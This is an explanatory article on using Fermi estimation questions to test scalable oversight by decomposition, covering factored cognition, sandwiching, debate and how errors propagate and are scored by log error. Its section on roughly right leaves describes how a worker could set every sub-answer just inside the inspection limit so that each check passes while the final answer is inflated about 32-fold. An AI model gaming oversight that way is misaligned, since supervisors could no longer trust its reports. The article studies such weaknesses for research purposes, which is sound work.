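# Fermi estimation questions as a test of oversight by decomposition, scored by log error

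## Fermi questions and the problem of checking work beyond the checker

A Fermi question asks for a quantity that is impractical to measure, so people have to estimate it from rough knowledge and arithmetic. Examples are how many dump trucks it would take to carry away Mount Everest and how many people are in the air over Europe right now. The questions are named after the physicist Enrico Fermi. At the first atomic bomb test in 1945, he dropped scraps of paper as the blast wave passed him and used them to estimate that the bomb had the force of 10 kilotons of TNT. Muehlhauser (2013), in *Fermi Estimates*, gives the true figure as 20 kilotons and calls the guess remarkably accurate for so little data.

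Interviewers and science competitions use such questions to see how people reason, and AI researchers give them to language models for much the same purpose. For instance, a prompt in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tells the model to break the quantity into "a short chain of factors" and combine them into one number. Researchers who study AI supervision care more about the chain than the number because they want to know whether people can oversee hard work by dividing it into pieces small enough to check. Fermi questions suit this research because they are easier to divide than most.

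### A school's water, worked through

"How many litres of water does a school use each week?" comes from realFP, a public data set of Fermi questions that Kalyan, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *How Much Coffee Was Consumed During EMNLP 2019?*, gathered from web pages, quizzes and Olympiads. The solution in the data set first splits the question in two: how many days are there in a week, and how much water does the school use in a day? The daily figure then splits again, into the water one student uses in a day and the number of students. With 18 litres per student and 516 students, the arithmetic runs:

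18 litres × 516 students = 9,288 litres a day

9,288 litres × 7 days = 65,016 litres a week

The questions and the two multiplications form a decomposition tree. Its *root* is the main question, about the week. A *leaf* is a sub-question that somebody answers directly, without splitting it further. The three leaves here are the days in a week, the litres per student and the number of students. The daily total is between the root and the leaves because it is calculated by multiplying the litres per student by the number of students.

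The subject matter doesn't determine where the leaves of the tree are. Someone who doesn't know how many students a school has could split that question into the number of classes and the class size, adding a level to the tree. Kalyan and colleagues point out that the sub-questions of a Fermi question are usually Fermi questions themselves, so the splitting stops only where someone is willing to answer.

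A *direct estimate* is an answer to the root question given without a prescribed decomposition. A caretaker who hears the question and replies "fifty thousand litres, roughly" has given a direct estimate, even if they did some multiplying and dividing privately.

An experimenter grades an estimate against the *reference answer*, in this case 65,016 litres. This figure is less exact than it looks. The factor of 7 is beyond dispute, but 18 and 516 are someone's figures for a typical school, and Kalyan and colleagues warn that the facts and values in their data are "not always fully accurate". An estimator should not be penalised for missing the reference answer by a few thousand litres. Other reference answers rest on counts. For example, Muehlhauser's estimate that Americans buy 5 million new cars a year could be compared with an official figure of about 5.5 million for 2009.

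### When the supervisor cannot judge the work

People train AI systems largely by judging their output, which works as long as the judges can tell good work from bad. Scalable oversight refers to methods that help a supervisor judge work they could not do or check unaided. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, have in mind systems that "potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task at hand". A 2016 definition, which *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) presents alongside theirs, is about making good use of limited human oversight. These are somewhat different problems, since a supervisor may lack the time to check work they understand, or may be unable to understand it however much time they have.

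Several proposals try to deal with both by breaking the checking into parts. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes two of them, iterated amplification and recursive reward modeling, as ways to split a hard evaluation into simpler problems that humans can supervise and then recombine. Suppose a machine reports that the school uses 65,016 litres a week, and the supervisor has no idea whether that is a lot. The supervisor can still check whether a week has seven days, whether 516 is a believable number of students, and whether 18 litres a day is a believable amount for one student's drinking, washing and flushing, and then verify the two multiplications. Each check is easy, and the verdicts are passed up the tree to the root.

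That list omits the awkward check of whether the tree itself is right. If the 18 litres leave out the kitchen and the playing field, every leaf can pass inspection while the total is too low. A supervisor who checks only the leaves therefore has to trust whoever chose the branches, unless that choice is checked separately.

It is far from settled whether any of this applies to the work people most want to supervise. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes the same scheme, in which humans check subtasks and those judgments are used to assess the main task, but says it is unclear whether existing proposals work for research tasks that lack clear standards of success. *Comprehension Audits* reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production. The evidence therefore has to come from experiments, and what they show depends heavily on which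 tasks the experimenters pick.

### Many workers who each see little

Proposals that rely on splitting a task assume that factored cognition works, meaning that a hard task can be solved through small pieces of work, each done by someone who sees little of the whole. The non-profit Ought made factored cognition the subject of its main research project in 2018. In Ought's set-up, a person receives one question in a separate workspace and can answer it, write notes, or ask sub-questions. Each sub-question goes to a different person, who has the same options. Only questions and answers pass between workspaces, and each person has perhaps 15 minutes.

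People are deliberately isolated so that a supervisor can inspect their reasoning. If one person thought about the problem for a week, much of the reasoning would stay in that person's head. When nobody works for more than a quarter of an hour, whatever the group knows has to pass through messages that somebody else can read. Dividing the work this way could also spare everyone from reading a long document in full. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) consider a question about the largest risks in a hundred-page design document. They hope that people could divide it into questions about smaller and smaller parts of the document, until each question depends on an isolated fact.

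A *worker* here is a person or model that answers one question or sub-question under a limit on time or on how much text it reads and writes. Ought (2018) tried a limit of 90 seconds per workspace and came to favour a cap on text, such as 400 characters in and out. With language models, the experimenter can withhold the rest of the problem. *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning* (2025) uses a prompt to tell the model assigning the work that its workers won't see the original problem or each other's sub-problems.

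The question about the school's water would take five workers. The first receives the root question and asks two sub-questions. The second worker answers one of them with "7". The third gets the other, about daily use, and asks two more, which the fourth and fifth answer with "18 litres" and "516". The third multiplies these and returns 9,288, which the first multiplies by 7 to return 65,016. The fourth worker never learns that the root question asks for a weekly total or that it concerns a school of 516.

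This is an inefficient way to find out about a school's water, since one person could do it alone in a minute. The procedure is worth testing because it might also answer questions that no worker could answer alone under the same limits. Ought later stressed that factored cognition is primarily a research question about whether complex thinking can be divided into small, meaningful pieces at all, and that even if it can, safe AI systems would still have to be built on top of it. The limits on workers are also a stand-in. Experimenters can't yet recruit people whom an AI system outclasses at everything, so they handicap ordinary people instead. A shortage of time or context is easy to impose this way, but it is less clear whether it resembles a shortage of understanding.

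### Why the experimenter has to know the answer

Any method of this kind is hard to test. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) describe the problem for debate, a relative of amplification in which two AI systems argue before a human judge. Debate is meant for questions with no other source of truth, because if there were one, the system could be trained on it directly. But without one, nobody can tell whether debate gave the right answer. They propose starting in domains where "the experimenters know the answer but the judge would not".

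The experimenter must know the answer, and the workers must not. Without the answer, an experimenter can see that five workers agreed on 65,016 litres but can't tell whether they were right. If a worker already knows the answer, the experiment tests memory. Irving and Askell also want plausible wrong answers and enough questions for meaningful statistics. They admit that some of their requirements conflict, since a task should be neither too hard nor too easy.

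Bowman and colleagues build the condition into an experimental design called sandwiching, which they take from a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra. The model knows more about the task than the non-experts in the experiment but less than the experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who only grade the results at the end. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the design to people who describe the software they want in plain language and cannot judge the resulting code.

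Two details of the 2022 version bear on Fermi questions. Bowman and colleagues replaced the experts with a stored set of correct answers. A reference answer can do the experts' job and costs much less than a panel of specialists. To keep the non-experts ignorant, they also left out one participant from each group of five. That participant had beaten the model when working alone, and so no longer needed the help being studied.

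Fermi questions fit this design imperfectly, because by definition they concern quantities that are impractical to measure, yet the experimenter needs a value to grade against. One solution is to choose quantities that somebody has measured, such as car sales, and keep the figure from the workers, though a worker might still find or remember it. The other is to accept a careful estimate as the reference answer, as with the school, but this makes the scores less reliable because the reference answer is itself uncertain.

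### What a right-or-wrong grade throws away

An experimenter who knows the correct answer still has to decide how to score the group's answer. Ought (2020) had judges assess arguments about film reviews, with each judge seeing a single step, and scored the group on whether it correctly classified a claim as true or false. Random guessing would get half of these verdicts right, so a correct verdict may be luck. A wrong verdict doesn't show how far off the group was. Experimenters therefore need many questions to judge the group's performance, and these are hard to run when each question needs a whole tree of workers.

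Marking a numerical answer only right or wrong discards information about the size of the error. Suppose an experimenter marks the school question "right" for any estimate within a factor of ten of 65,016 litres. An estimate of 7,000 litres passes and one of 6,000 fails, although they are practically the same. The 7,000 estimate also gets the same mark as 64,000, which is nearly perfect, and the 6,000 estimate gets the same mark as 6 billion.

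Medical statisticians have complained about this habit for years. Altman and Royston (2006), in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, object to sorting patients into "hypertensive" and the rest when the analyst has their actual blood pressure. *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)* adds that using only two categories loses the most information. The point also holds for language models. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, recommend replacing accuracy with a continuous measure where that separates good models from bad ones more reliably.

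### Three attractions and two doubts

One reason Fermi questions appeal to oversight researchers is that they break down naturally into a tree of sub-questions. The sub-questions are short, a worker can often answer one without knowing what it is for, and ordinary arithmetic combines the answers into a final estimate.

Fermi questions also allow a graded score. An experimenter can measure how far off an estimate is by recording its log error, the number of powers of ten by which it is too high or too low.

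Public question sets such as realFP supply reference answers, and some also supply a worked tree for every question, so researchers do not have to write their own for each new experiment.

Ought (2018) was nonetheless wary of using Fermi judgments as a substitute for the thinking it wanted to study, because lessons from a substitute may not generalise. One doubt is that human workers can often look up the answers, and language models used as workers may have been trained on them. Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, barred participants from searching online because doing so "would trivialize the task".

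The other doubt is that many of the breakdowns are so easy that success proves little. Ought conceded that there was "a bit of a sleight of hand" in offering Fermi estimation as an example of decomposition, because problems far beyond a human overseer would require general methods of learning and reasoning that seem much harder to get right.

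## How an estimate divides into sub-questions and how their errors combine

realFP stores the worked solution to the school question as a small program that a computer can run. Kalyan and colleagues added one such program to every question in the set, and the grammar they wrote for it is short. Some statements only record something under a label: a sub-question, a number with its unit, or a supporting fact in plain English. The other statements compute. A computing statement either applies an operator to sub-questions or takes a recorded number as the answer to a sub-question and names the fact behind it. There are four operators: add, subtract, multiply and divide.

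In the school example, the root question is Q0, and its rule, `Q0 -> Mul(Q1, Q2)`, multiplies the days in a week by the daily water use. Q1 is a leaf with the rule `Q1 -> A1 because F1`, where A1 is the number 7 and F1 is the sentence that a week has seven days. Q2 has the rule `Q2 -> Mul(Q3, Q4)`, which multiplies the water per student by the number of students. Q3 and Q4 are also leaves, each with a number and a supporting fact. To run the program, the computer works down from Q0 until it reaches numbers, multiplies on the way back up, and returns 65,016.

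The computer calculates the result from the rules and the numbers alone. The wording of the sub-questions and facts is there for human readers, so the reasoning it describes can be wrong even when the answer is good. Kalyan and colleagues give an example from T5, a Google language model that they trained further on Fermi questions. To estimate how many people are airborne over Europe, T5 wrote a program that multiplied 10,000 people in the air by 10 "stations in Europe" and got 100,000. That is close to the reference answer of 85,090, so a supervisor who saw only the number would approve it, even though the reasoning is nonsense.

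### Emptying Mount Everest by two routes

Kalyan and colleagues ask how many dump trucks it would take to empty Mount Everest. One way to answer is to divide the volume of the mountain by the volume of a truck. Few people know either figure, so both are Fermi questions in turn. Treating the mountain as a cone replaces its volume with a height and a base radius, which are easier to picture. Five isolated workers might handle the question like this, with figures chosen for illustration:

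| Worker | Receives | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | How many dump trucks would it take to empty Mount Everest? | 10.5 billion, after asking workers 2 and 5 and dividing |
| 2 | What is the volume of Mount Everest in cubic metres? | 105 billion, after asking workers 3 and 4 and applying the formula for a cone |
| 3 | How high is Mount Everest in metres? | 4,000 |
| 4 | What is the radius of Mount Everest's base in metres? | 5,000 |
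| 5 | How many cubic metres does a dump truck hold? | 10 |

Workers 3 and 4 don't know that they are describing a cone, and Everest has no obvious bottom. It rises about 4 kilometres above the high ground around it and 8.8 kilometres above sea level. If worker 3 returns 8,800 metres, the height given in atlases, and the base has a 5-kilometre radius, the cone has 2.2 times the volume of one 4 kilometres high and doesn't match the mountain measured from either level. If both workers start from sea level and keep the same slope, the volume grows by a factor of 2.2 cubed, or more than ten. Worker 2 could have prevented the confusion by stating in both sub-questions where the mountain begins.

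Kalyan and colleagues also suggest a different tree. How many trucks would it take to empty Mount Rainier, and how many Rainiers fit in Everest? Multiplying the two gives the same quantity, and the route suits someone who has a feel for Rainier's size. On paper the detour is harmless:

(Rainier ÷ truck) × (Everest ÷ Rainier) = Everest ÷ truck

The assumed size of Rainier cancels out if both halves of the estimate use the same figure. A person working alone will probably use one figure throughout. Two isolated workers may use different figures, and if one figure is three times the other, the mismatch multiplies or divides the answer by three.

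Different trees for the same question can be used to check each other. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* suggests applying several decompositions to one problem and reconciling the results into a single estimate. If two trees give answers that differ by a factor of a hundred, at least one of them contains a mistake, even if every leaf looked fine. Agreement is weaker evidence when the trees share an input. Both Everest trees, for example, depend on someone's estimate of Everest's size.

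### Mistakes in the tree and mistakes in the leaves

MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Art of Approximation in Science and Engineering* (2008) recommends drawing the tree because it makes mistakes "in the numbers or the structure" easier to find. The two kinds of mistake need different checks. A leaf error is a wrong number for a clear sub-question. A tree error is the error left in the root when every leaf has its true value.

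T5 made plain leaf errors when it estimated how many jelly beans fill a bucket. It divided the volume of the bucket by the volume of a bean, as the reference program does. But it put the bucket at 0.005 cubic feet, against a reference figure of 0.67, and the bean at 0.0005, against 0.00012. The result was 10 beans, while the reference answer is 5,583. Anyone checking the first leaf would have noticed that 0.005 cubic feet is about 140 millilitres, less than a mug holds.

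The reference program has a small tree error of its own because it omits the air between beans in a bucket. Balls poured into a container fill only about 64% of the space. If beans pack about as well, dividing the bucket's volume by a bean's volume gives an answer roughly 1.6 times too high, even if every leaf estimate is exact. Kalyan and colleagues used the same division as a template for synthetic questions of the form "How many x fit in y?", so the error recurs wherever x is a solid object that packs loosely.

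T5 double counts when it estimates the number of cigarettes smoked throughout history. Its program includes the same question twice, how many cigarettes people in the US smoke each year, and multiplies the two answers, 10 by 10. Checking the units catches this error, because multiplying cigarettes per year by cigarettes per year doesn't give a number of cigarettes. It also catches a forgotten conversion from weeks to days. But it doesn't catch the error in the reference program for the same question, which multiplies 6.9 trillion cigarettes sold a year by the 157 years since cigarettes went on sale commercially. The units are right and both leaves may be accurate, but multiplying them assumes that people in the nineteenth century smoked at the modern rate.

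Better arithmetic cannot repair a bad tree either. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models in Fermi Estimation*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) had small language models list their factors and let a calculator multiply them. The average error was 0.54 orders of magnitude higher than with their ordinary prompt, and they attribute the increase to the choice of factors. The ordinary prompt also asked for a chain of factors, but only after the final number, so the ordinary answers may have been close to direct guesses. If so, decomposition did worse than near-direct guessing. Other experiments separate tree errors from leaf errors by giving workers a finished tree or finished leaf values.

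### How the errors add up

Suppose the tree is right and the answer is a product of several leaves. The log error of a leaf is the base-10 logarithm of the estimate divided by the true value. Call these errors e₁, e₂ and so on, up to eₙ for the last of n leaves. Since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, the log error of the root is

E = e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ

When the calculation divides by a leaf, that leaf's log error is subtracted. In the jelly bean example, the error for the bucket is −2.13 and the error for the bean is +0.62, so the error at the root is −2.13 − 0.62 = −2.75. The errors would have partly cancelled in a product, but they compound in a quotient because one leaf was too low and the other too high. Kalyan and colleagues describe the miss as more than three orders of magnitude, but their figures give 2.75. If the tree itself is wrong, the total also includes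 the log error it would have with perfect leaves. Leaving out the air between the beans contributes about +0.19.

To judge a method over many questions, treat the leaf errors as random. Each has an average, its *bias*, and a *spread*, meaning its standard deviation in orders of magnitude. A spread of 0.3 corresponds to a typical miss by a factor of two, and 1.0 to a factor of ten. The variance is the square of the spread. For the root,

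bias = b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ

variance = σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σₙ² + 2 × (the covariances of all pairs of leaves)

Here b and σ are the bias and spread of each leaf. The covariance of two leaves is their correlation r times the two spreads. r is 0 if the errors in the two leaves are unrelated, and 1 if they rise and fall in exact proportion. When all n leaves have the same spread σ and every pair has the same correlation r, the variance is nσ² × [1 + (n − 1)r].

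Now compare five leaves that each have a spread of 0.3 with a direct guess at the root that has a spread of 1.0.

| Method | Calculation | Spread of the root | As a factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct guess | none | 1.00 | 10 |
| Five independent leaves | √(5 × 0.09) | 0.67 | 4.7 |
| Five leaves, correlation 0.5 | √(5 × 0.09 × 3) | 1.16 | 14.5 |
| Five leaves, correlation 1 | 5 × 0.3 | 1.50 | 32 |

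Splitting an estimate into sub-questions is clearly better than guessing the answer directly when the errors on the sub-questions are independent. If those errors have a correlation of 0.5, splitting is worse, even though the individual answers are just as accurate. The two methods perform equally well at a correlation of about 0.31.

Bias adds error separately from spread. If workers overestimate each of the five leaves by a factor of 1.5, the root comes out too high by a factor of 1.5⁵, or 7.6, which is a log error of 5 × 0.176, or 0.88. The spread doesn't reveal this bias, since repeated estimates may cluster around the wrong value. Combining the bias with the independent spread of 0.67 gives a root mean square error of √(0.88² + 0.67²), or about 1.11, which is worse than the direct guess if that guess is unbiased. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, give a smaller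 example in which two components that are each 20% too high make the product 44% too high. They warn that positively correlated errors "can be explosive".

Isolating the workers stops them from copying one another's numbers, but their errors can still be correlated if they read the same newspapers or were trained on the same data. Asking the same model again may not help much either, since Fortuna and Bertalanič found that a model's repeated answers to a question mostly share the same error.

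Isolation also prevents some useful corrections. The oil-imports example from MIT OpenCourseWare multiplies the number of American cars by the miles each one drives, the gallons per mile and the barrels per gallon. It then doubles the result to cover other uses of oil and halves it because only part of the oil is imported. The example uses 300 million cars, one for every American, which the notes describe as a bit large, so it lowers the annual mileage from 15,000 to 10,000. This deliberately makes the two errors negatively correlated, which an isolated worker who saw only the mileage question couldn't have done. The estimate is 3 billion barrels a year, against a true figure of 3.7 billion for 2006. The correction barely changed the size of the error here, because 15,000 miles gives 4.5 billion, about as far above the true figure as 3 billion is below it.

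For a quotient, the covariance term in the formula changes sign, so positively correlated errors partly cancel. Somebody who overestimates the volumes of both Mount Everest and a truck by a factor of three still gets the right number of trucks. When a leaf enters a product twice, its error is perfectly correlated with itself. The volume of a cone depends on the square of its radius, so an error in the radius counts double, and worker 4 deserves more scrutiny than worker 3.

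In a sum, unlike a product, the effect of an error depends on the size of the part it affects. Suppose the school's students use 9,288 litres a day and its kitchen uses 300. Overestimating the kitchen's use tenfold raises the total by only 28%, while overestimating the students' use tenfold raises it almost tenfold. As long as all the parts are positive, the total can't be off by a larger factor than the worst-estimated part, which makes sums much safer than products.

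Errors in the sub-questions do the most damage when the estimate is a difference. If 100,000 people move to a city in a year and 95,000 leave, the net gain is 5,000. An estimator who gets departures right but puts arrivals 10% too high gets 15,000, three times the right answer. If arrivals are instead 10% too low, the result is −5,000, which has no real logarithm, so the log error is undefined. A shared percentage error isn't magnified here either, because if both flows are 10% too high, the difference is also 10% too high.

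### When splitting beats guessing

Measured by mean squared log error, splitting a question into a product beats a direct guess when

(t + b₁ + … + bₙ)² + variance of the root < B² + S²

where t is the tree error, B is the bias of the direct guess and S is its spread. If the tree is right, nothing is biased, and the leaves are independent and equally uncertain, this reduces to σ < S/√n. With five leaves and a direct guess whose spread is 1.0, each leaf needs a spread below 0.45, which is a factor of 2.8. So it isn't enough for the leaves to be slightly easier than the root. The same test applies at every further split: replacing a leaf that has a spread of 0.3 with two new ones pays only if each of them has a spread below about 0.21.

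MacGregor and Armstrong say that the target should be hard to estimate, the parts should have smaller relative errors than the target, and those errors should not have strong positive correlations. One of their questions, about yearly immigration from Argentina to the United States, did not meet the second condition because the parts were as uncertain as the target. The gap between the lower and upper quartiles of people's estimates was 1.00 order of magnitude for direct guesses and 2.14 for decomposed ones. Experiments are needed to find out how often people's estimates meet these conditions.

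When the leaves of a Fermi estimate are independent, their errors partly cancel because some estimates are too high and others too low. This is why the spread in the example is 0.67 and not 1.50, though 0.67 is still more than twice the spread of any single leaf. People often defend Fermi estimates by saying that the errors cancel, which is appealing partly because averaging does reduce error, but a Fermi estimate multiplies its leaves. Averaging the logarithms of five independent estimates of the *same* quantity reduces a spread of 0.3 to 0.13, while multiplying five estimates of *different* quantities increases it to 0.67.

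MIT OpenCourseWare notes give a more careful version of the claim, suggesting that the more one subdivides, the better. In their model, a person guessing a quantity far outside everyday experience misses by a third of its exponent, so for a true value of 10¹², the guess is either 10⁸ or 10¹⁶. If the person instead splits the quantity into 16 equal factors of 10^0.75, and each guess misses by a quarter of an order of magnitude up or down at random, the spread of the product is √16 × 0.25, or 1 order of magnitude, compared with 4 for the single guess.

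Random cancellation explains only part of the improvement. The model also assumes that each factor's error shrinks in exact proportion to its exponent, from 4 to 0.25. Even if all 16 errors were in the same direction, they would total 4, so under this assumption splitting can never do worse than guessing the whole quantity directly. The notes also overstate their simulated results, describing the four products as mostly within a factor of ten of the truth when two of them miss by 1.5 orders of magnitude.

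The bigger problem is that an exponent depends on the unit. The school uses 65,016 litres of water a week, or about 65 cubic metres. On this model, a guesser would miss by 1.6 orders of magnitude in litres and by 0.6 in cubic metres, despite knowing just as much about the water.

The proof sketch by Sempere (2022), in *Introduction to Fermi estimates*, has the same weakness. It assumes independent guesses whose logarithms follow a bell curve centred on the truth, with mean m and standard deviation s. The logarithm of a product of n such guesses has mean nm and standard deviation √n × s, so the ratio of standard deviation to mean falls towards zero as n grows. Sempere takes this to show that splitting improves the estimate. But the standard deviation, which is the actual error in orders of magnitude, grows with n, and the ratio falls only because the mean grows faster. Sempere argues that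 the ratio doesn't depend on the unit of measurement. That is true for ordinary quantities but not for their logarithms, because changing the unit shifts m but does not change s.

Both arguments contain the sensible idea that splitting can turn a quantity nobody can picture into several that people know fairly well. The leaf errors may then shrink by much more than the formula requires. Whether they do depends on what the estimators know, so we can't work it out by arithmetic.

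Even when the condition holds, a direct guess will often be closer on a given question. If the errors are unbiased, bell-shaped and independent, with spreads of 0.67 for splitting and 1.0 for guessing, the guess is closer about 38% of the time. An experimenter who compared the two methods on only a handful of questions could easily reach the wrong conclusion.

### Roughly right leaves under a wrong root

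If a supervisor approves any leaf that seems to be within a factor of two of the truth, a root that is the product of five leaves can still be off by a factor of 2⁵, or 32. If honest workers scatter their estimates evenly over the permitted range on a log scale, the typical miss is only a factor of about 2.4. But oversight matters most when the errors may not be random. A worker who wants a high answer can set each leaf just under twice its true value, so that every leaf passes inspection and the root is almost 32 times too high.

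A supervisor could set stricter limits. To guarantee that a product of five leaves is within a factor of ten, each leaf must be within a factor of about 1.6. To guarantee a factor of two, each must be within about 15%, which nearly requires measuring the leaves, and Fermi estimation is supposed to avoid that. Limits on the leaves don't cover tree errors, so the tree still needs its own check.

Researchers studying debate between AI systems have met a similar problem with claims that are either true or false. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) analyses a debate in which one system, the prover, splits a claim into sub-claims and another, the estimator, assigns each a probability. Its guarantee that an honest prover can win applies only to *stable* arguments, where small changes in the sub-claims' probabilities don't have large effects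 on the truth of the main claim. The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, because it cannot distinguish the correct ones from the false ones. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that broke the main theorem, and a revision dated July 2026 corrects this.

The idea carries over loosely to Fermi questions when somebody has to act on the answer. The claim that the school uses more than 5,000 litres a week is stable, because the estimates of 18 litres per student and 516 students would both have to be too high by a factor of 3.6 to make it false. The claim that it uses more than 50,000 litres is unstable, because lowering each estimate by about 12%, to 15.8 litres and 452 students, brings the total just below 50,000, and a supervisor would have no grounds for rejecting either lower figure.

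## Scoring an estimate by its log error

Once the workers have combined their leaves into one estimate, the experimenter can grade it by its log error, log₁₀(estimate ÷ reference answer), which is 1 for a tenfold overestimate and −1 for a tenfold underestimate. The *absolute log error* drops the sign and gives only the size of the miss. The *error ratio* expresses that size as a factor, calculated by dividing the larger of the estimate and the reference answer by the smaller. An absolute log error of 1 is an error ratio of 10, and 0.3 is a ratio of about 2.

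For the school, the estimates of 7,000 and 6,000 litres, which fell on opposite sides of the factor-of-ten pass mark, have log errors of −0.97 and −1.03. The estimate of 64,000 litres has a log error of −0.01, and the estimate of 6 billion litres has a log error of +4.97.

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, graded business students' answers by the error ratio. In their example, the true value is 10, and answers of 2 and 50 are equally wrong because both miss by a factor of 5. The absolute errors are 8 and 40, which would make the second answer look five times worse. Armstrong and his colleagues liked the ratio because it made errors on different questions comparable and gave students no reason to skew their answers up or down.

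Percentage error rewards guessing too low. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) simulated 100,000 days of a volatile asset and three forecasters predicting its value. One knew the process that generated the values and predicted the true average for each day, one always predicted 5, and one always predicted 0.05. The last had by far the lowest average percentage error. A positive guess can never be more than 100% too low, but it can be any percentage too high, so guessing close to zero is safe. Log error removes this advantage, because a guess close to zero misses by many orders of magnitude.

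To summarise many questions, researchers should average the log errors rather than the ratios. In one group that Armstrong and colleagues tested, the median direct guess missed the number of American families by a factor of 1.3 and the number of postcards sent to a radio contest by a factor of 831. The average of the two ratios is 416, almost all of which comes from the postcard question. The log errors are 0.11 and 2.92, and they average 1.52, or a factor of 33. The signed average is also useful because it shows bias. Two workers with log errors of +1 and −1 have a signed average of 0 and an absolute average of 1.

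### Pooling by the geometric mean

If three people put the school's weekly use at 6,500, 65,000 and 650,000 litres, the arithmetic mean is 240,500, because the largest estimate dominates the sum. But the low and high estimates are each one order of magnitude from the middle one, so the sensible compromise is 65,000, which is the geometric mean. The geometric mean of n estimates is the nth root of their product, and it can also be calculated by averaging their logarithms and converting back.

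Log error suits the way people's estimates usually scatter. Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021), in *Crowd control*, note that raw estimates tend to have a long tail of very high values, while their logarithms are close to symmetric. Log error also makes the pooled estimate easy to score, since its signed log error is the average of the members' signed log errors. Averaging cancels errors in opposite directions but doesn't reduce an error that every member shares.

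The geometric mean reduces the effect of outliers but doesn't remove it. If four workers are exactly right and a fifth is 30 orders of magnitude too high, the pooled estimate is still a million times too high, whereas the median is exactly right. A single answer of zero makes the geometric mean zero. Jayles and colleagues generally prefer the median of the logs for a different reason, which is that log estimates have a sharper peak and fatter tails than a bell curve, and the median locates the centre of such a distribution better.

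*Aggregation mechanisms for crowd predictions*, however, reports an experiment with four jars in which the geometric mean was farther from the true value than the arithmetic mean or the median in almost all cases, though only narrowly. The geometric mean can never be higher than the arithmetic mean, so it will do worse whenever a crowd guesses low enough, and Jayles and colleagues describe underestimating large quantities as a common human bias. The arithmetic mean may then be more accurate because its upward pull happens to offset the crowd's low guesses.

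### The fp-score, and what ignorance earns

Kalyan and colleagues grade answers to realFP with a formula they call the fp-score, where A′ is the estimate and A the reference answer:

fp-score = max{0, 1 − |log₁₀(A′/A)| / 3}

An exact answer earns 1, an answer off by a factor of ten earns 0.67, one off by a factor of a hundred earns 0.33, and one off by a factor of a thousand or more earns 0. The idea comes from the Science Olympiad, an American school competition. According to the paper, contestants there get full points for the right order of magnitude and lose a third of the points for each order they are off.

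The competition's recent rules differ slightly. Under Science Olympiad's *Fermi Questions* (2024), teams of up to two write only an exponent and earn 5 points if it is right, 3 if it is off by one and 1 if it is off by two. A team that is off by one order of magnitude therefore loses two fifths of the points rather than one third. Abrams, who ran the event in Delaware for more than 25 years, gives the same scale in the guide *Fermi Questions*.

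A bigger difference is that the fp-score is continuous. Abrams tells contestants not to waste time arguing about the length of a toothpick, because an error of a factor of two or three will probably still give the right exponent. An error of a factor of two lowers the fp-score by 0.10, and a factor of three lowers it by 0.16. *LLM for Complex Reasoning Task* (2025) reuses the formula but wrongly describes it as giving a full score to any answer within the same order of magnitude, which is how the contest works.

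Published scores are worth recomputing. T5's estimate of 10 jelly beans to a bucket was off by 2.75 orders of magnitude, so its fp-score should be 1 − 2.75/3, or about 0.08, but Kalyan and colleagues report 0.00. Their score of 0.98 for T5's estimate of 100,000 people in the air over Europe agrees with the formula. The discrepancy is small, but a reader who trusted the 0.00 would conclude that the jelly bean estimate was off by a factor of at least 1,000.

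A low fp-score is hard to interpret without knowing what score someone could get by ignoring the question. Kalyan and colleagues tried answering every question in realFP with the same number, testing constants from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰, and found that always answering 1,000 scores 0.22. They also trained a small regression network to predict a number directly from an encoding of the question's text, with no sub-questions or arithmetic. It scored 0.32 after training on both realFP and their synthetic questions. T5's direct answers scored 0.21, slightly below the score for always answering 1,000.

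The constant does this well because it scores above zero whenever the reference answer is between 1 and a million, as many are. If a question set had answers spread evenly over those six orders of magnitude, always answering 1,000 would score 0.5. Scores from different question sets therefore can't be compared unless the researchers also report the best constant's score on each.

Kalyan and colleagues interpret a score of 0.22 as an average miss of two to three orders of magnitude. The average is 2.34 orders of magnitude if every miss of more than three is counted as exactly three, so the real average could be far higher.

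### Cut-offs, caps and squares

Other researchers convert the log error into a grade differently. Fortuna and Bertalanič call an answer correct to the order of magnitude if its absolute log error is at most 0.5, which allows a factor of about 3.2 either way. For their main results, they cap each absolute log error at 5 and then take the average. The fp-score is also a capped error, with the cap at 3 and the scale reversed so that higher is better. Squared log error has no cap and penalizes large misses much more heavily.

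| Estimate is off by a factor of | Absolute log error | Within half an order? | fp-score | Capped at 5 | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.30 | yes | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.60 | no | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 1 | no | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 | no | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| 10 billion | 10 | no | 0 | 5 | 100 |

The case for a cap comes partly from forecaster training. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (Greenberg, 2018) recommends giving every score a floor and a ceiling, so that a comparison between two people depends on many predictions rather than the one or two worst. Greenberg warns that without these limits, it may take many more predictions to measure anyone's skill.

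The choice of score also changes what a sensible worker should answer. If a worker thinks the answer has a 40% chance of being 1,000, a 30% chance of being 100,000 and a 30% chance of being a billion, asking for a "best estimate" is ambiguous. Gneiting works out which answer minimizes the expected penalty for a given belief under various scores, and his results carry over to the log scale.

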